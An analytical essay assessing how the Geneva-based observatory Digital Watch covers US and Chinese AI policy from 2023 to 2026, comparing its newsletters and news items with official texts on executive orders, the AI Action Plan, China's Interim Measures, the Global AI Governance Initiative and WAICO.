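# How Digital Watch reports on US and Chinese AI policy

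## What Digital Watch is and how it reports national policy

Digital Watch is an online observatory of digital policy. The non-profit DiploFoundation runs it from Geneva as part of a Swiss government initiative. Its staff publish short news items, newsletters and a library of official documents for diplomats, officials and others who have to follow rule-making on subjects such as cybersecurity, competition law and children's safety online. In 2023, artificial intelligence became the subject of much of this work. Since then the United States has made AI policy largely through presidential orders and plans, while China has combined binding rules at home with proposals for new international bodies. It matters who writes such news summaries and how, because a diplomat in a small mission may know both countries' policies mainly through them.

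### Who runs it and who pays

The governments of Malta and Switzerland established DiploFoundation, or Diplo, as an independent non-profit in 2002, according to *DiploFoundation & Geneva Internet Platform*, a profile on the website of ITU, the UN telecommunications agency. Diplo mainly trains diplomats. It operates Digital Watch through the Geneva Internet Platform (GIP), a venue for digital policy debates that it launched with the Swiss authorities on 8 April 2014, according to Astruc (2014), *Geneva Internet Platform Launches*. GIP's own page says that the Swiss foreign ministry and the Federal Office of Communications initiated the platform and sit on its steering committee with the canton of Geneva. The page does not describe what the committee decides.

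Digital Watch launched on 28 September 2015. According to a press release from the Internet Society (2015), a non-profit with chapters around the world, the society and the GIP launched the observatory jointly, and the new site covered 42 policy issues and 335 policy instruments. The Geneva Internet Platform's *GIP Digital Watch* (2016) still listed the society as a partner. Digital Watch's current About page mentions only the Swiss authorities and Diplo.

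The site's footer credits the Swiss Confederation and the canton of Geneva with supporting the platform. How much they pay for the observatory is harder to establish, because the accounts in DiploFoundation's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) show Diplo's income as a single line, without donors or a separate budget for Digital Watch. That income was about €3.15 million, up from €2.86 million in 2023. Elsewhere in the report, Diplo thanks Malta, the European Union and the Ford Foundation for money that went to scholarships and civil-society projects. Diplo also has working ties with both the United States and China. The US mission to the UN in Geneva supported a series of technology briefings for diplomats in 2023 and 2024, and in July 2024 Diplo hosted a summer school for 22 students from the Beijing Institute of Technology. These training projects are not evidence that either country influences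 Digital Watch's news coverage.

Digital Watch calls itself a "neutral one-stop shop", and DiploFoundation's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) claims that the site "objectively collates" developments. The same report says that the GIP advances Swiss foreign policy priorities in the digital field. Both can be true. Switzerland has no AI giant to defend against Washington or Beijing, but it does want digital rules to be made in Geneva. Its strategy for 2021–2024, summarised in Digital Watch's *The Swiss Digital Foreign Policy Strategy 2021–2024*, promotes the GIP by name. If Switzerland's interest as sponsor affects the coverage, it is more likely to show in warmth towards UN processes than in a preference for either power. An outside rater, Van Zandt (2026), scores the observatory "High" for factual reporting and "Left-Center" for bias in *Digital Watch*, an entry on the site Media Bias Fact Check.

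### What each format can carry

Digital Watch mostly publishes short news items. Diplo counted more than 3,500 of them in 2023, about ten a day, and more than 3,000 in 2024. A typical item covers one event in four or five short paragraphs, which leaves room for the main facts and a reaction or two but not for explaining how a law works. In January 2026, for example, Digital Watch reported that the US had cleared Nvidia's H200 chip, an advanced AI processor, for sale to China. Two sentences gave the conditions: outside testing, a cap at half the volume sold to US customers, and assurances against military use. The item cited only unnamed "analysts" on whether anyone could enforce them.

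Tag pages list such items by subject, newest first. The one that opens with Digital Watch's *TikTok restructures operations for US market* (2026) covers several weeks of news about China, including three items on the H200 decision. One reports strong criticism of the decision by Anthropic's chief executive, another gives its terms, and a third assesses it as strategy. The page doesn't combine them into one account, and a reader going down it reaches the criticism before the decision. Readers can use tag pages to find out that something happened and roughly when, but will struggle to work out from them how one measure changed another.

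The weekly newsletter, DW Weekly, began in 2020 and came out 47 times in 2023 and 48 times in 2024. In 2023 the newsletter opened with a long "highlight". In Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #121* (2023), dated 24 July, the highlight covered the voluntary safety commitments that seven American AI companies had just made to the White House, with separate passages on the commitments, the industry's response and the likely effect abroad. A roundup followed, in which most stories ended with a paragraph headed "Why is it relevant?", and then a calendar of the week ahead. The layout had changed by the summer of 2025. Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #223* (2025), which covers 25 July to 1 August, consists of a letter that touches on about ten subjects, a digest of a Diplo blog post, a "Radar" of one-line teasers and a reading corner. It summarises the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's July 2025 strategy,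 in one paragraph, and readers have to go to the blog for the argument.

The monthly newsletter, which Diplo published ten times a year in 2023 and 2024 in English and French, has more room than the weekly. The November 2023 issue (Digital Watch, 2023) opens with a summary of the month by theme, followed by longer articles. One covers the US executive order of October 2023 alongside a Chinese initiative, the G7's principles and a British summit, so a reader can compare the two countries on one page. However, the issue's passage on the executive order follows Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #134* (2023) almost point by point, including the judgement that the order was the government's most substantial effort so far to regulate AI. The monthly could therefore repeat a mistake in the weekly, and agreement between them is little evidence that either is correct.

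Finally, Digital Watch has a library, which held more than 1,800 documents by the end of 2023, from national strategies to international instruments. Its summary of the Swiss strategy, for example, gives the date of adoption, the parliamentary request behind it and the main fields of action. A reader can tell from such a summary whether the document is the right one, but still needs the government's own text for the wording of a duty or an exemption.

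### Report, interpretation and forecast

All these formats mix reports, interpretations and forecasts, which have to be checked in different ways. Readers can compare a report of an event with the official text or the record. An interpretation assigns a meaning or motive to the event, so readers have to judge how well the facts support it. They can check a forecast only once the outcome is known.

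The highlight in issue 121 reported that seven companies had agreed to safeguards and interpreted the announcement as a shift away from the "laissez-faire approach of previous years". It then predicted an executive order, suggested that the order might cover safety, security and trust, as the commitments did, and added that a focus on China's growth in AI was possible but less likely. Phrases such as "one possibility" and "though less likely" mark these guesses, so readers can easily recognise them and fairly test them later.

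A short item gives readers less help in telling events from plans and forecasts. Digital Watch's *China showcases AI innovation and global cooperation at World Intelligence Expo 2026* (2026) covers a four-day fair that the Tianjin and Chongqing city governments hosted in Tianjin. Most of the text describes the fair itself, including its more than 700 exhibitors, its seven zones, and speeches by two vice ministers and the head of the National Data Administration. It also reports a plan. Ke Jixin, a vice minister of industry, said the ministry would advance its "AI+ manufacturing" initiative. A reader can confirm that Ke said this, but would need other evidence to learn whether the ministry did it. The body also includes an unattributed forecast that exhibitors would release more than 200 products, technologies and research reports during the fair.

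Then comes a paragraph under the heading "Why does it matter?", and with it the interpretation. Its three sentences make the following claims:

- The fair reflects a Chinese effort to use AI for industrial upgrading and competitiveness. The officials' speeches bear this out, since they spoke of little else.
- Datasets for particular industries matter because data infrastructure is becoming a core part of industrial policy. The item does report a Chinese plan for such datasets, in carmaking and shipbuilding among other sectors. The wider trend is Digital Watch's own assertion, without a second example.
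- China uses AI events to strengthen partnerships, especially with countries interested in smart cities, fintech, healthcare technology and digital infrastructure. The body names the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan and mentions fintech and medical technology, but it has nothing on smart cities. It also records that representatives "discussed potential cooperation", which is some way short of a partnership.

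The item is still a fair summary of what the Chinese hosts wanted visitors to take away. Every speaker in it is either a Chinese official or a foreign representative interested in working with China. It includes no complaints from exhibitors, no outside estimate of how far Chinese factories have adopted AI, and no comparison with last year's promises. The heading helps a reader in a hurry by separating most of the interpretation from the news, but the remark that the event "highlighted China's interest" in cooperation appears above it, among the facts. The January 2026 items on the tag page have no such heading, and the writer attributes the interpretation in them to unnamed "analysts", "experts" and "critics".

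### Who writes it, and with what tools

Issues 121 and 134 of DW Weekly, both from 2023, name Stephanie Borg Psaila, Diplo's director of digital policy, as author and Virginia Paque as editor. Borg Psaila's own opinions appear in the text. After quoting a Meta executive who hoped the voluntary commitments would be a model for other governments, she remarked in brackets that it was unclear what he meant, since other countries already had laws or drafts. Issue 223, two years later, is signed only "DW Team", so readers can attribute its judgements only to the institution, except in the blog post, which the newsletter credits to Jovan Kurbalija, Diplo's executive director. The change of signature does not mean that the editors had left, since Borg Psaila and Paque both still appear in the 2024 staff list, which also includes an editor for Digital Watch, Andrijana Gavrilović.

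Bylined work also contained errors. Issue 121 reports that Chinese hackers read the email of the US ambassador to China, and names the ambassador as Terry Branstad. The Wall Street Journal story behind the item was about Nicholas Burns, who held the post in 2023. Issue 223 refers to "former President Trump" six months into his second term. A second reader with the original source open would catch errors like these.

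Digital Watch discloses little about its sourcing and editing. The About page mentions a team of more than 30 experts from around the world and some data-mining, and the site invites outside contributions to the observatory in its footer. The About page does not explain how staff choose sources, who checks items before publication or how the site corrects errors. It doesn't mention AI either, although Diplo writes about its AI tools at length elsewhere.

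The clearest case is event reporting. Diplo first used its own system on a UN Security Council session in May 2023. The system transcribes speech, retrieves relevant material and generates a report, and Diplo's specialists adapt the underlying language models to diplomatic use. On 18 July 2023 the Council held its first debate on AI, and Digital Watch's *The UN Security Council session on AI for peace and security* (2023) offered a report attributed to the tool, under the name DiploGPT. DW Weekly covered the debate in its own roundup the following Monday and linked to the tool's summary of country positions, which it labelled AI-generated. Digital Watch's *Insights from UN Security Council’s AI meeting, key takeaways* (2023) also gives the AI-generated report its own heading. A later collection of such reports, which includes Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting*, opens with a warning that errors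 and gaps may occur and that readers should check the official UN record.

It is less clear whether Digital Watch uses AI for its ordinary news. In 2024 Diplo reported "AI-assisted curation" at Digital Watch and a further integration of AI into "content production and delivery", giving event reports and translation tools as examples. Curation could mean anything from finding stories to drafting them. Neither the World Intelligence Expo item nor issue 223 has an AI label, but someone may still have used such a tool on them. Their prose style doesn't settle the question, since people and language models both write flat summaries.

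### The policy events, by date

- **21 July 2023:** Seven US companies make voluntary AI safety commitments to the White House.
- **15 August 2023:** China's Interim Measures on public generative AI services take effect.
- **17 October 2023:** The US Department of Commerce tightens export controls on advanced chips.
- **18 October 2023:** Xi Jinping announces the Global AI Governance Initiative.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs the 2023 executive order on AI.
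- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revokes that order.
- **23 July 2025:** The Trump administration publishes the AI Action Plan.
- **26 July 2025:** China proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.
- **January 2026:** The US clears sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, with conditions.
- **July 2026:** Twenty-nine countries found WAICO, with its seat in Shanghai.

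## Executive orders and plans in the coverage of the United States

American AI policy since 2023 has taken several legal forms, which differ in whom they bind and how easy they are to undo. A diplomat who reads in a newsletter that Washington "requires" something needs to know which form that policy takes.

| Form | Whom it binds | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The companies that sign, by their own promise only | A company stops keeping it |
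| Executive order | Federal agencies, and companies only where a statute already gives the president power over them | The same president or a later one revokes it, or a court strikes it down |
| Policy plan | Nobody, until an agency or the president acts on it | The administration drops or replaces it |
| Statute | Whomever the text names | Congress repeals or amends it, or a court strikes it down |

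On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. He couldn't revoke the law that required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's US operations or face a ban, because Congress had passed it. He could only order a 75-day delay in enforcement. Digital Watch reported the delay in its monthly issue for February 2025 and said, reasonably, that it left TikTok in legal limbo. The same article wrongly dates the Supreme Court's ruling on the law to 19 January, which was the deadline for a sale. The Court ruled on 17 January.

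### The companies' promises of July 2023

Seven companies made commitments to the Biden White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In issue 121 of DW Weekly, Digital Watch sorted their promises under the White House's headings of safety, security and trust. The companies promised to have both their own and outside experts test systems before release for dangers such as help with biological or cyber attacks. They also promised to guard their model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), let outsiders report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and publish what their systems could and could not do.

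Digital Watch judged that the commitments mostly covered things the companies already did or had announced. It pointed out that OpenAI was exploring watermarks and that Microsoft said it was already doing everything on the list and more. The judgement is plausible, but the evidence comes largely from the companies, which had good reason to appear ahead of the government's demands, and exploring watermarks falls short of using them. A promise to continue an existing practice can also be useful, since a company that tests its models today may be tempted to stop when a rival pulls ahead. The issue briefly makes a stronger criticism, that the commitments applied mainly to models more powerful than the best then available. Most of the products people were using in July 2023 therefore fell outside them.

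The headline called the commitments a "precursor to White House regulations", and the text compared them with the AI Pact, a European Commission scheme to prepare companies for the EU's AI Act. The forecast was easy to make, because Biden had said he would take executive action "in the weeks ahead", the White House had confirmed that it was drafting an order, and the commitments were to last only until regulations on similar matters took effect. The order came fourteen weeks after the issue, somewhat later than the summer date officials had given. It covered safety and security, as Digital Watch had guessed, along with many other subjects.

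A subheading in the same issue, "AI laws on the horizon", has proved less accurate. The White House had said that it was also working on bipartisan legislation, but more than three years later binding safeguards were stuck in Congress. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

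### What the 2023 executive order required

Issue 134 came out on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed the order, and Digital Watch highlighted three points. The first was safety: developers of the most powerful systems would have to share test results and other critical information with the government, and AI in critical infrastructure would have to meet rigorous standards. The second was a "somewhat sectoral" approach: health officials would promote responsible AI in healthcare, the Commerce Department would write guidance on watermarks, and the Justice Department would address algorithmic discrimination. Third, the order would make it easier for skilled foreigners to study and work in the United States, and put money, data and computing resources into research.

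All three are fair choices, but the heading above them, "Executive order targets federal agencies' deployment of AI", describes them poorly. An agency deploys AI when it uses a system in its own work, for instance to sort benefit claims. The duty to share test results falls on private developers, and the three departments in the sectoral example were mostly told to guide or police other people's use of AI. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the order set standards in eight areas, one of which was government use of AI. The heading could accurately have described the order as giving work to agencies, which most executive orders do.

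Digital Watch also wrote that the order "lacks enforcement teeth", though it carried the constitutional weight to manage federal agencies. That is right for most of the order. A company that ignored the watermarking guidance, for example, would have broken no law. But the reporting duty was based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president place demands on private industry for national defence. According to Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025), developers whose systems posed risks to national security, the economy, public health or safety had to hand over test results before releasing those systems to the public.

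The order told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports within 90 days from companies developing models above a set amount of computing power, so companies had to report only once the secretary demanded it. Under the Act, wilfully refusing to supply information that the government lawfully demands is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is too small to deter a company like Google, but an executive might fear prison. The order did not let officials stop a release, however bad the results. The government could therefore compel information and do little more. That is still more power than "lacks enforcement teeth" suggests, and it applied to the provision that the issue had put first.

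In the monthly issue for November, by contrast, Digital Watch wrote that developers "are now mandated" to share their results, although Commerce had until late January 2024 to impose the requirement. Neither issue mentions the Defense Production Act. Someone who read both would find the duty described as already in force in one and as unenforceable in the other, with no way to reconcile the two.

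The weekly described Congress's role more carefully than some of the trade press did. It said that the order called for bipartisan legislation on matters such as data privacy, whereas MeriTalk wrote that the order "directed Congress" to approve it, which a president cannot do. But the weekly also compared the order with "other emerging laws such as the EU's AI Act", as if an executive order were a law. Digital Watch was more exact in a later item, *Trump Executive Order revises US cyber policy and sanctions scope*, which notes that one limit on sanctions appears in the White House fact sheet but not in the text of the order. Comparing Biden's order with its fact sheet in the same way would have turned up the Act.

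### Two orders in January 2025

Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, identifies the order that revoked it as "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", dated 20 January. That order revoked more than 70 earlier orders, by the count in Perkins Coie's *Trump Reverses Biden's AI Policy and Charts New Course on AI*, and did not replace the AI order.

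The revocation immediately halted the safety and transparency requirements on developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). But Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the recommendations and reports agencies had already completed would probably stay in place unless agencies made an effort to replace them.

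Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It set a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and told agencies to identify anything they had done under Biden's order that conflicted with it. IAPP's *AI, digital policy shifts increase under latest Trump executive orders* explains that agency heads could decide which measures to change or drop. The White House budget office had 60 days to rewrite the rules on the government's own use of AI, and White House staff had 180 days to produce a plan. A summary that treated the two orders as one would therefore be misleading, because the duty on developers had already ended by 23 January, while the fate of much of the rest was still undecided.

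Digital Watch's own account of either order is hard to find. *DW Newsletter # 195* (2025) covers 10–17 January and leads with TikTok. *DW Newsletter # 197* covers 24–31 January and mentions neither order. Searches turn up neither issue 196, which should cover the week of both orders, nor a news item on either. The February monthly, which reviews January, reports two other orders that Trump signed on 20 January, one on the TikTok delay and one on online censorship. Its "AI governance" entry for the inauguration covers which technology executives attended. The site carries so many news items that a short report may well exist, but someone who relied on these three newsletters would not have learned that the main federal policy on AI had gone.

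The omission is odd in issue 197 because its whole opening letter is about what technology companies stood to gain from Trump. The letter reports that Elon Musk gave $277 million to the campaign and political committees and that Amazon and Meta each gave a million dollars for the inauguration, and it argues that executives were seeking "regulatory leniency". It illustrates this with antitrust cases and self-driving cars. The best example would have been Trump's decision a few days earlier to lift the duty to report safety tests, whether or not the donations had anything to do with it.

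### The AI Action Plan

The plan that Executive Order 14179 required appeared on 23 July 2025. The law firm O'Melveny describes its three pillars as speeding up innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. Trump signed three executive orders the same day to carry out key parts of the plan. One aimed to keep ideological bias out of AI models that the government buys, another to speed up permits for AI infrastructure, and the third to promote exports of American AI.

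Apart from those orders, the plan consists mostly of recommendations. It recommends, for example, that the budget office work with agencies to revise or repeal rules that needlessly hinder AI, and that agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award funding, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Three Executive Orders*. A state with strict AI rules would not lose funding unless an agency acted on the second recommendation.

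The paragraph on the plan in issue 223, which Digital Watch condensed from Jovan Kurbalija's blog post, lists open-source AI, lighter regulation and national security as the main themes. It also covers the plan's treatment of job losses, bias and cybersecurity, its support for retraining workers, its aim of bringing allies into an American framework and its scepticism of multilateral regulation. These topics are all in the plan, but the paragraph omits infrastructure, which is one of the plan's three pillars and the subject of one of the three orders. Open-source AI, listed first in the summary, is one topic within the innovation pillar. The emphasis is Kurbalija's and makes for an interesting essay, but it poorly reflects how much weight the plan gives each topic.

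The issue also doesn't say which parts of the plan had legal force. It mentions a push for "anti-woke" AI in government contracts as one of Trump's policies, but not that he had signed a separate order on it. It omits Executive Order 14179, so readers don't learn where the plan came from.

Digital Watch says that the plan has 103 recommendations, while the White House announced "over 90" policy actions and O'Melveny says "around ninety". The figure of 103 is technically consistent with the White House's, but the newsletter doesn't explain how it was counted. Totals can differ depending on whether a bullet point with two tasks counts as one recommendation or two, so the figure is best credited to Diplo when quoted.

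Digital Watch mistakenly calls Trump "former President Trump" in a sentence about technology companies endorsing his deregulation plans. Read alone, the sentence suggests that the companies were supporting a politician out of office rather than the government in power. The previous paragraph attributes the plan to the White House, so most readers would have understood that he was in office. Six months earlier, issue 197 had misspelled his name as "Tramp".

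### Federal policy up to the 2026 Accord

The government's page, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists four more executive orders on AI between the end of September 2025 and June 2026. Two of them concern regulation. In one, from December 2025, Trump called for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard to replace fifty state ones. Only Congress can override state laws with federal law, as Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump’s Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence”* (2025) points out, so the order relies on the powers that a president does have.

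According to Latham & Watkins (2026), the order of 2 June 2026 gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to work with the government before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that agreed to it at a White House meeting in early August. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the text. Under Biden's order, the government could demand test results by statute, but by the summer of 2026 it was asking companies to provide early access to new models voluntarily.

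The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive had called on the industry to slow down and Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", as Lau and colleagues recount. Six companies promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump signed the Accord and issued an executive order the same day, but the Accord itself is a voluntary commitment, like the promises of July 2023, with more detail about who does the checking. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, bluntly described the terms as requiring the companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

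Digital Watch continued to cover Washington during this period. *December 2025 and January 2026 in retrospect* (2026) reports the US withdrawal from many international organisations and treaties. According to the Digital Watch index of issues, the February 2026 monthly has a piece on Anthropic's break with the Pentagon over ethical safeguards. Searches turn up no Digital Watch report on the Accord, but this is weak evidence of a gap because search engines can take months to index the site's newer pages.

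Issue 121 asked how much of what the companies promised in 2023 they were already doing, and whether rules would follow. Both questions also apply to the Accord. For the second, 2023 is a poor precedent, because Biden's officials were already drafting an order when the seven companies signed. In 2026, the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was still considering whether to give the Accord legal force.

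## Rules, declarations and organisations in the coverage of China

Chinese regulators can suspend a chatbot whose provider breaks the Interim Measures. The Global AI Governance Initiative is a declaration of principles and imposes no duties on governments. The World AI Conference is an annual event in Shanghai, and attending it does not commit a government to anything. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body that states join by signing a treaty. Digital Watch recognised the Interim Measures as binding but got some of their content wrong. It made a bigger mistake in describing the Global AI Governance Initiative as if it were an organisation with members.

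### The Interim Measures against a published translation

Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #120* (2023) came out on 17 July, four weeks before the Interim Measures took effect. Its highlight sorted countries into three groups: those with little or no interest in regulating generative AI, those whose legislators were discussing rules, and those that had enacted them. It placed the EU, the United States and Canada in the second group and China alone in the third.

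That is fair if only new rules written for generative AI count. But the same issue reported that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI under consumer protection law and could fine the company or temporarily suspend ChatGPT. A country in the middle group could therefore already punish an AI company under older laws.

The newsletter then made eight points about the Chinese rules. It credited its translation to OpenAI, which presumably means someone put the Chinese text through ChatGPT. Readers can check the newsletter against Digital Policy Alert's *China*, a published translation that is also unofficial. The table compares six of the points.

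| Subject | Digital Watch, issue 120 | Digital Policy Alert's translation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The rules cover services that offer generated content, but do not define "services" | Article 2 covers services that generate text, images, audio, video or similar content for the public in China |
| Values | Bans content contrary to "core socialist values", such as violence and obscenity | Article 4 also bans content that subverts state power, damages the national image or undermines national unity |
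| Discrimination | Prohibits discrimination of any type | Article 4 requires "effective measures" to prevent it |
| Training data | Must not infringe privacy or intellectual property | Article 7 also requires legitimate sources and steps to improve accuracy, objectivity and diversity |
| Labelling | Providers must make clear that AI produced the content | Article 12 requires marks on content such as images and videos, under separate rules on "deep synthesis" |
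| Security assessment | Required for services that could influence public opinion | Article 17 also requires these services to file their algorithms |

Digital Watch was wrong that the rules leave services undefined. Article 2 defines them, and Article 22 defines a provider, which can be anyone who offers the technology through a programming interface. Digital Watch was also concerned that the exemption for research bodies, enterprises and others might be too broad. The exemption is wide enough that a bank could use a language model internally to sort loan applications without coming under the rules. But it applies only if the service is not offered to the public, so a university that opened its chatbot to everyone would have to comply.

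The difference on discrimination matters more to a company. Digital Watch predicted that firms would find the rule extremely difficult to obey, since people build their own biases into algorithms. A ban on every discriminatory answer would be that difficult, but a duty to take effective measures is easier to meet, because a provider can show officials its tests and filters even if the model sometimes fails.

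The newsletter's heading reads "Core social values", although the text below it uses "socialist". Its examples, violent and obscene material, are more misleading than this mistake. Many countries restrict such material, so a reader learns little about what distinguishes the Chinese rule. The ban on damaging the national image would have been a far more informative example.

Digital Watch called the rules "legally binding and enforceable" without describing the penalties. Under Article 21, officials first apply the penalties in existing laws, including those on cybersecurity and personal information. Where those laws provide none, officials can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Under Article 20, if a service from abroad breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China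 tells the relevant institutions to take technical measures against it. Article 20 is the best evidence for the newsletter's remark that US companies would have to follow China's rules if they wanted Chinese customers.

In July, the newsletter also asked whether the authorities would interpret the security assessment rule narrowly or broadly. Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #133* (2023) reported in October that, a few weeks after the measures took effect, eight major Chinese technology companies had obtained the Cyberspace Administration's approval to deploy conversational AI services. This partly answers the question, since it suggests that the regulator was treating general chatbots as services that could sway public opinion. The newsletter used the approvals to illustrate an industry-friendly approach and did not return to the question.

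Issue 120 calls the rules "Provisional Measures" and issue 133 calls them "interim measures", so someone searching the site needs to know that these are the same document. The newsletter doesn't show whether its mistakes came from the machine translation or from the writer's reading of it. Either way, a reader needs the Chinese text, or at least a second translation, to check the wording of a duty.

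### The draft rules on companion chatbots

On 27 December 2025, the Chinese regulator proposed rules for AI "boyfriend" and "girlfriend" services. Digital Watch was careful about their legal status. It called them a draft, gave 25 January as the closing date for comments, and mostly used "would" to describe the duties. Platforms would have to intervene when users showed signs of suicide or self-harm, and tell users that they were talking to an AI. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use AI companions. The draft would also bar chatbots from encouraging suicide or manipulating users emotionally.

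The headline is narrower than the proposal. The item paraphrases the regulator's definition, under which the draft covers systems that simulate human personality traits and emotional interaction. That could include a chatbot that plays a friend or a dead relative as well as one that plays a romantic partner. The item also reports a warning from Chinese legal experts that platforms may struggle to identify suicidal intent from language alone.

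A draft is not legally binding, and the final version may differ. Digital Watch described the Interim Measures, for example, as more relaxed than the April 2023 draft, which had covered research and educational institutions that the final text left out. A reader of the chatbot item should therefore look for a final text from the regulator and compare it with the draft before citing guardian consent as Chinese law.

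### Eleven suggestions, reported as "five aspects"

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in his opening speech at a forum on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure and trade links with other countries. Five days later, Digital Watch reported in issue 133 that the AI initiative would "focus on five aspects": AI development that serves human progress, mutual benefit without ideological blocs, a system for testing and assessing risks, frameworks based on consensus, and help for developing countries.

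The official text, which China's Ministry of Commerce posted as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), contains eleven suggestions. Five correspond to the newsletter's list, and the other six concern national sovereignty, the misuse and military use of AI, privacy, discrimination, ethics, and the use of AI to manage AI risks. Digital Watch took the five aspects from a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, so it may have reported the statement correctly, but a reader would have thought these five were the whole initiative.

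Two of the omissions matter especially to diplomats. Under the suggestion on sovereignty, countries should obey one another's laws when they supply AI products, and should not use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. Both points matter to governments that buy AI from abroad. The newsletter also reduced the last suggestion to help for developing countries, leaving out its support for discussions within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI. That omission is odd for an observatory whose Swiss sponsors want digital rules made in Geneva.

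Digital Watch usefully interpreted the passage against "exclusive groups" as a clear dig at Western allies. The official text supports this reading better than the newsletter's quotation does, because the next sentence in the official text opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. The United States had tightened its export controls on chips the day before Xi spoke. Issue 133 covers the controls later but does not connect them with the initiative.

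The ministry's page is dated 27 October, so Digital Watch could have used the full text for its November monthly. The monthly kept the five aspects but described them more firmly than the weekly had. Where the weekly said the initiative "would establish" a testing and assessment system, the monthly said it "establishes" one and "provides vital support" to developing nations. The official text says only that countries should promote the establishment of such a system and that "efforts should be made" to assist developing countries, without saying who would pay for either.

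### The expectation of 155 countries

According to Digital Watch, the initiative was "expected to bring together all 155 countries" in Belt and Road, which would make it one of the largest global forums on AI governance. The newsletter did not say who expected this. A few paragraphs later, it dropped the hedge and wrote that the initiative "will be" one of the largest forums.

Nothing in the official text supports the expectation. The text calls on "all countries", does not mention Belt and Road, and sets up no membership, meetings or secretariat. The newsletter seems to have inferred the participants from the venue, as its headline presents the initiative "as part of Belt and Road". But cooperating with China on ports and railways does not mean agreeing to its AI principles, let alone to joining a forum.

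Digital Watch also expected the initiative to be influential because of Belt and Road. China, using its own figures, credited that programme with nearly $1 trillion in investment, more than 3,000 projects, 420,000 jobs and 40 million people lifted out of poverty, and the newsletter concluded that "all of this" gave China leverage. Even if the figures are right, they show only that many governments have reason to listen to China, which still had to persuade them to act together on AI.

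The monthly repeated the figure of 155 in the same article as its entry on the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including China, and the EU signed a declaration. The 28 countries had agreed to a text, but Digital Watch named no country other than China that had endorsed the initiative. Readers comparing the two entries could still conclude that China had assembled a group more than five times as large.

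### From the World AI Conference to WAICO

China has held the World AI Conference since 2018 and has used it to launch documents and proposals. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) lists a Shanghai Declaration in 2024, followed in 2025 by a 13-point action plan on global AI governance and a call for an AI cooperation organisation. Premier Li Qiang made the call in his keynote speech, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an article from SESEC, a European project on standards in China.

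Digital Watch covered the 2025 conference in one sentence of issue 223, which reported that China had a global AI governance plan "proposing the establishment of an international AI cooperation organisation" to improve coordination and standard-setting. The newsletter correctly presented the organisation as a proposal, in contrast to its treatment of the 2023 initiative. But it described the organisation as part of the plan, while Thome lists the two separately, and it did not mention the conference, Li or Shanghai. The one-line items in the issue's "Radar" section do not cover the proposal either. An undated newsletter blurb on Digital Watch's home page includes "Xi calls for a global AI body", again without naming the organisation. Readers would have had trouble following the project from one mention to the next.

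A year after the proposal, 29 countries signed the organisation's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference opened, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), a notice from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. SESEC's list of the 29 includes China. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony, but WAICO operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global (2026) pointed out.

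Under the agreement, WAICO's Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. SESEC lists its priorities as building AI skills and capacity in developing countries, matching countries that need technology with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work on AI. The list does not include standard-setting, which Digital Watch had mentioned in 2025. WAICO's work may differ from these priorities, because it was still settling its leadership when SESEC wrote, and in August Thome found that little was known about the organisation.

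Digital Watch's library has a copy of the agreement, which SESEC cites as a source. Searches found no Digital Watch news item on the founding, though they can easily miss recent pages. The treaty is the most useful document to have, but without a news report, readers may not learn how many countries signed it or which ones did not.

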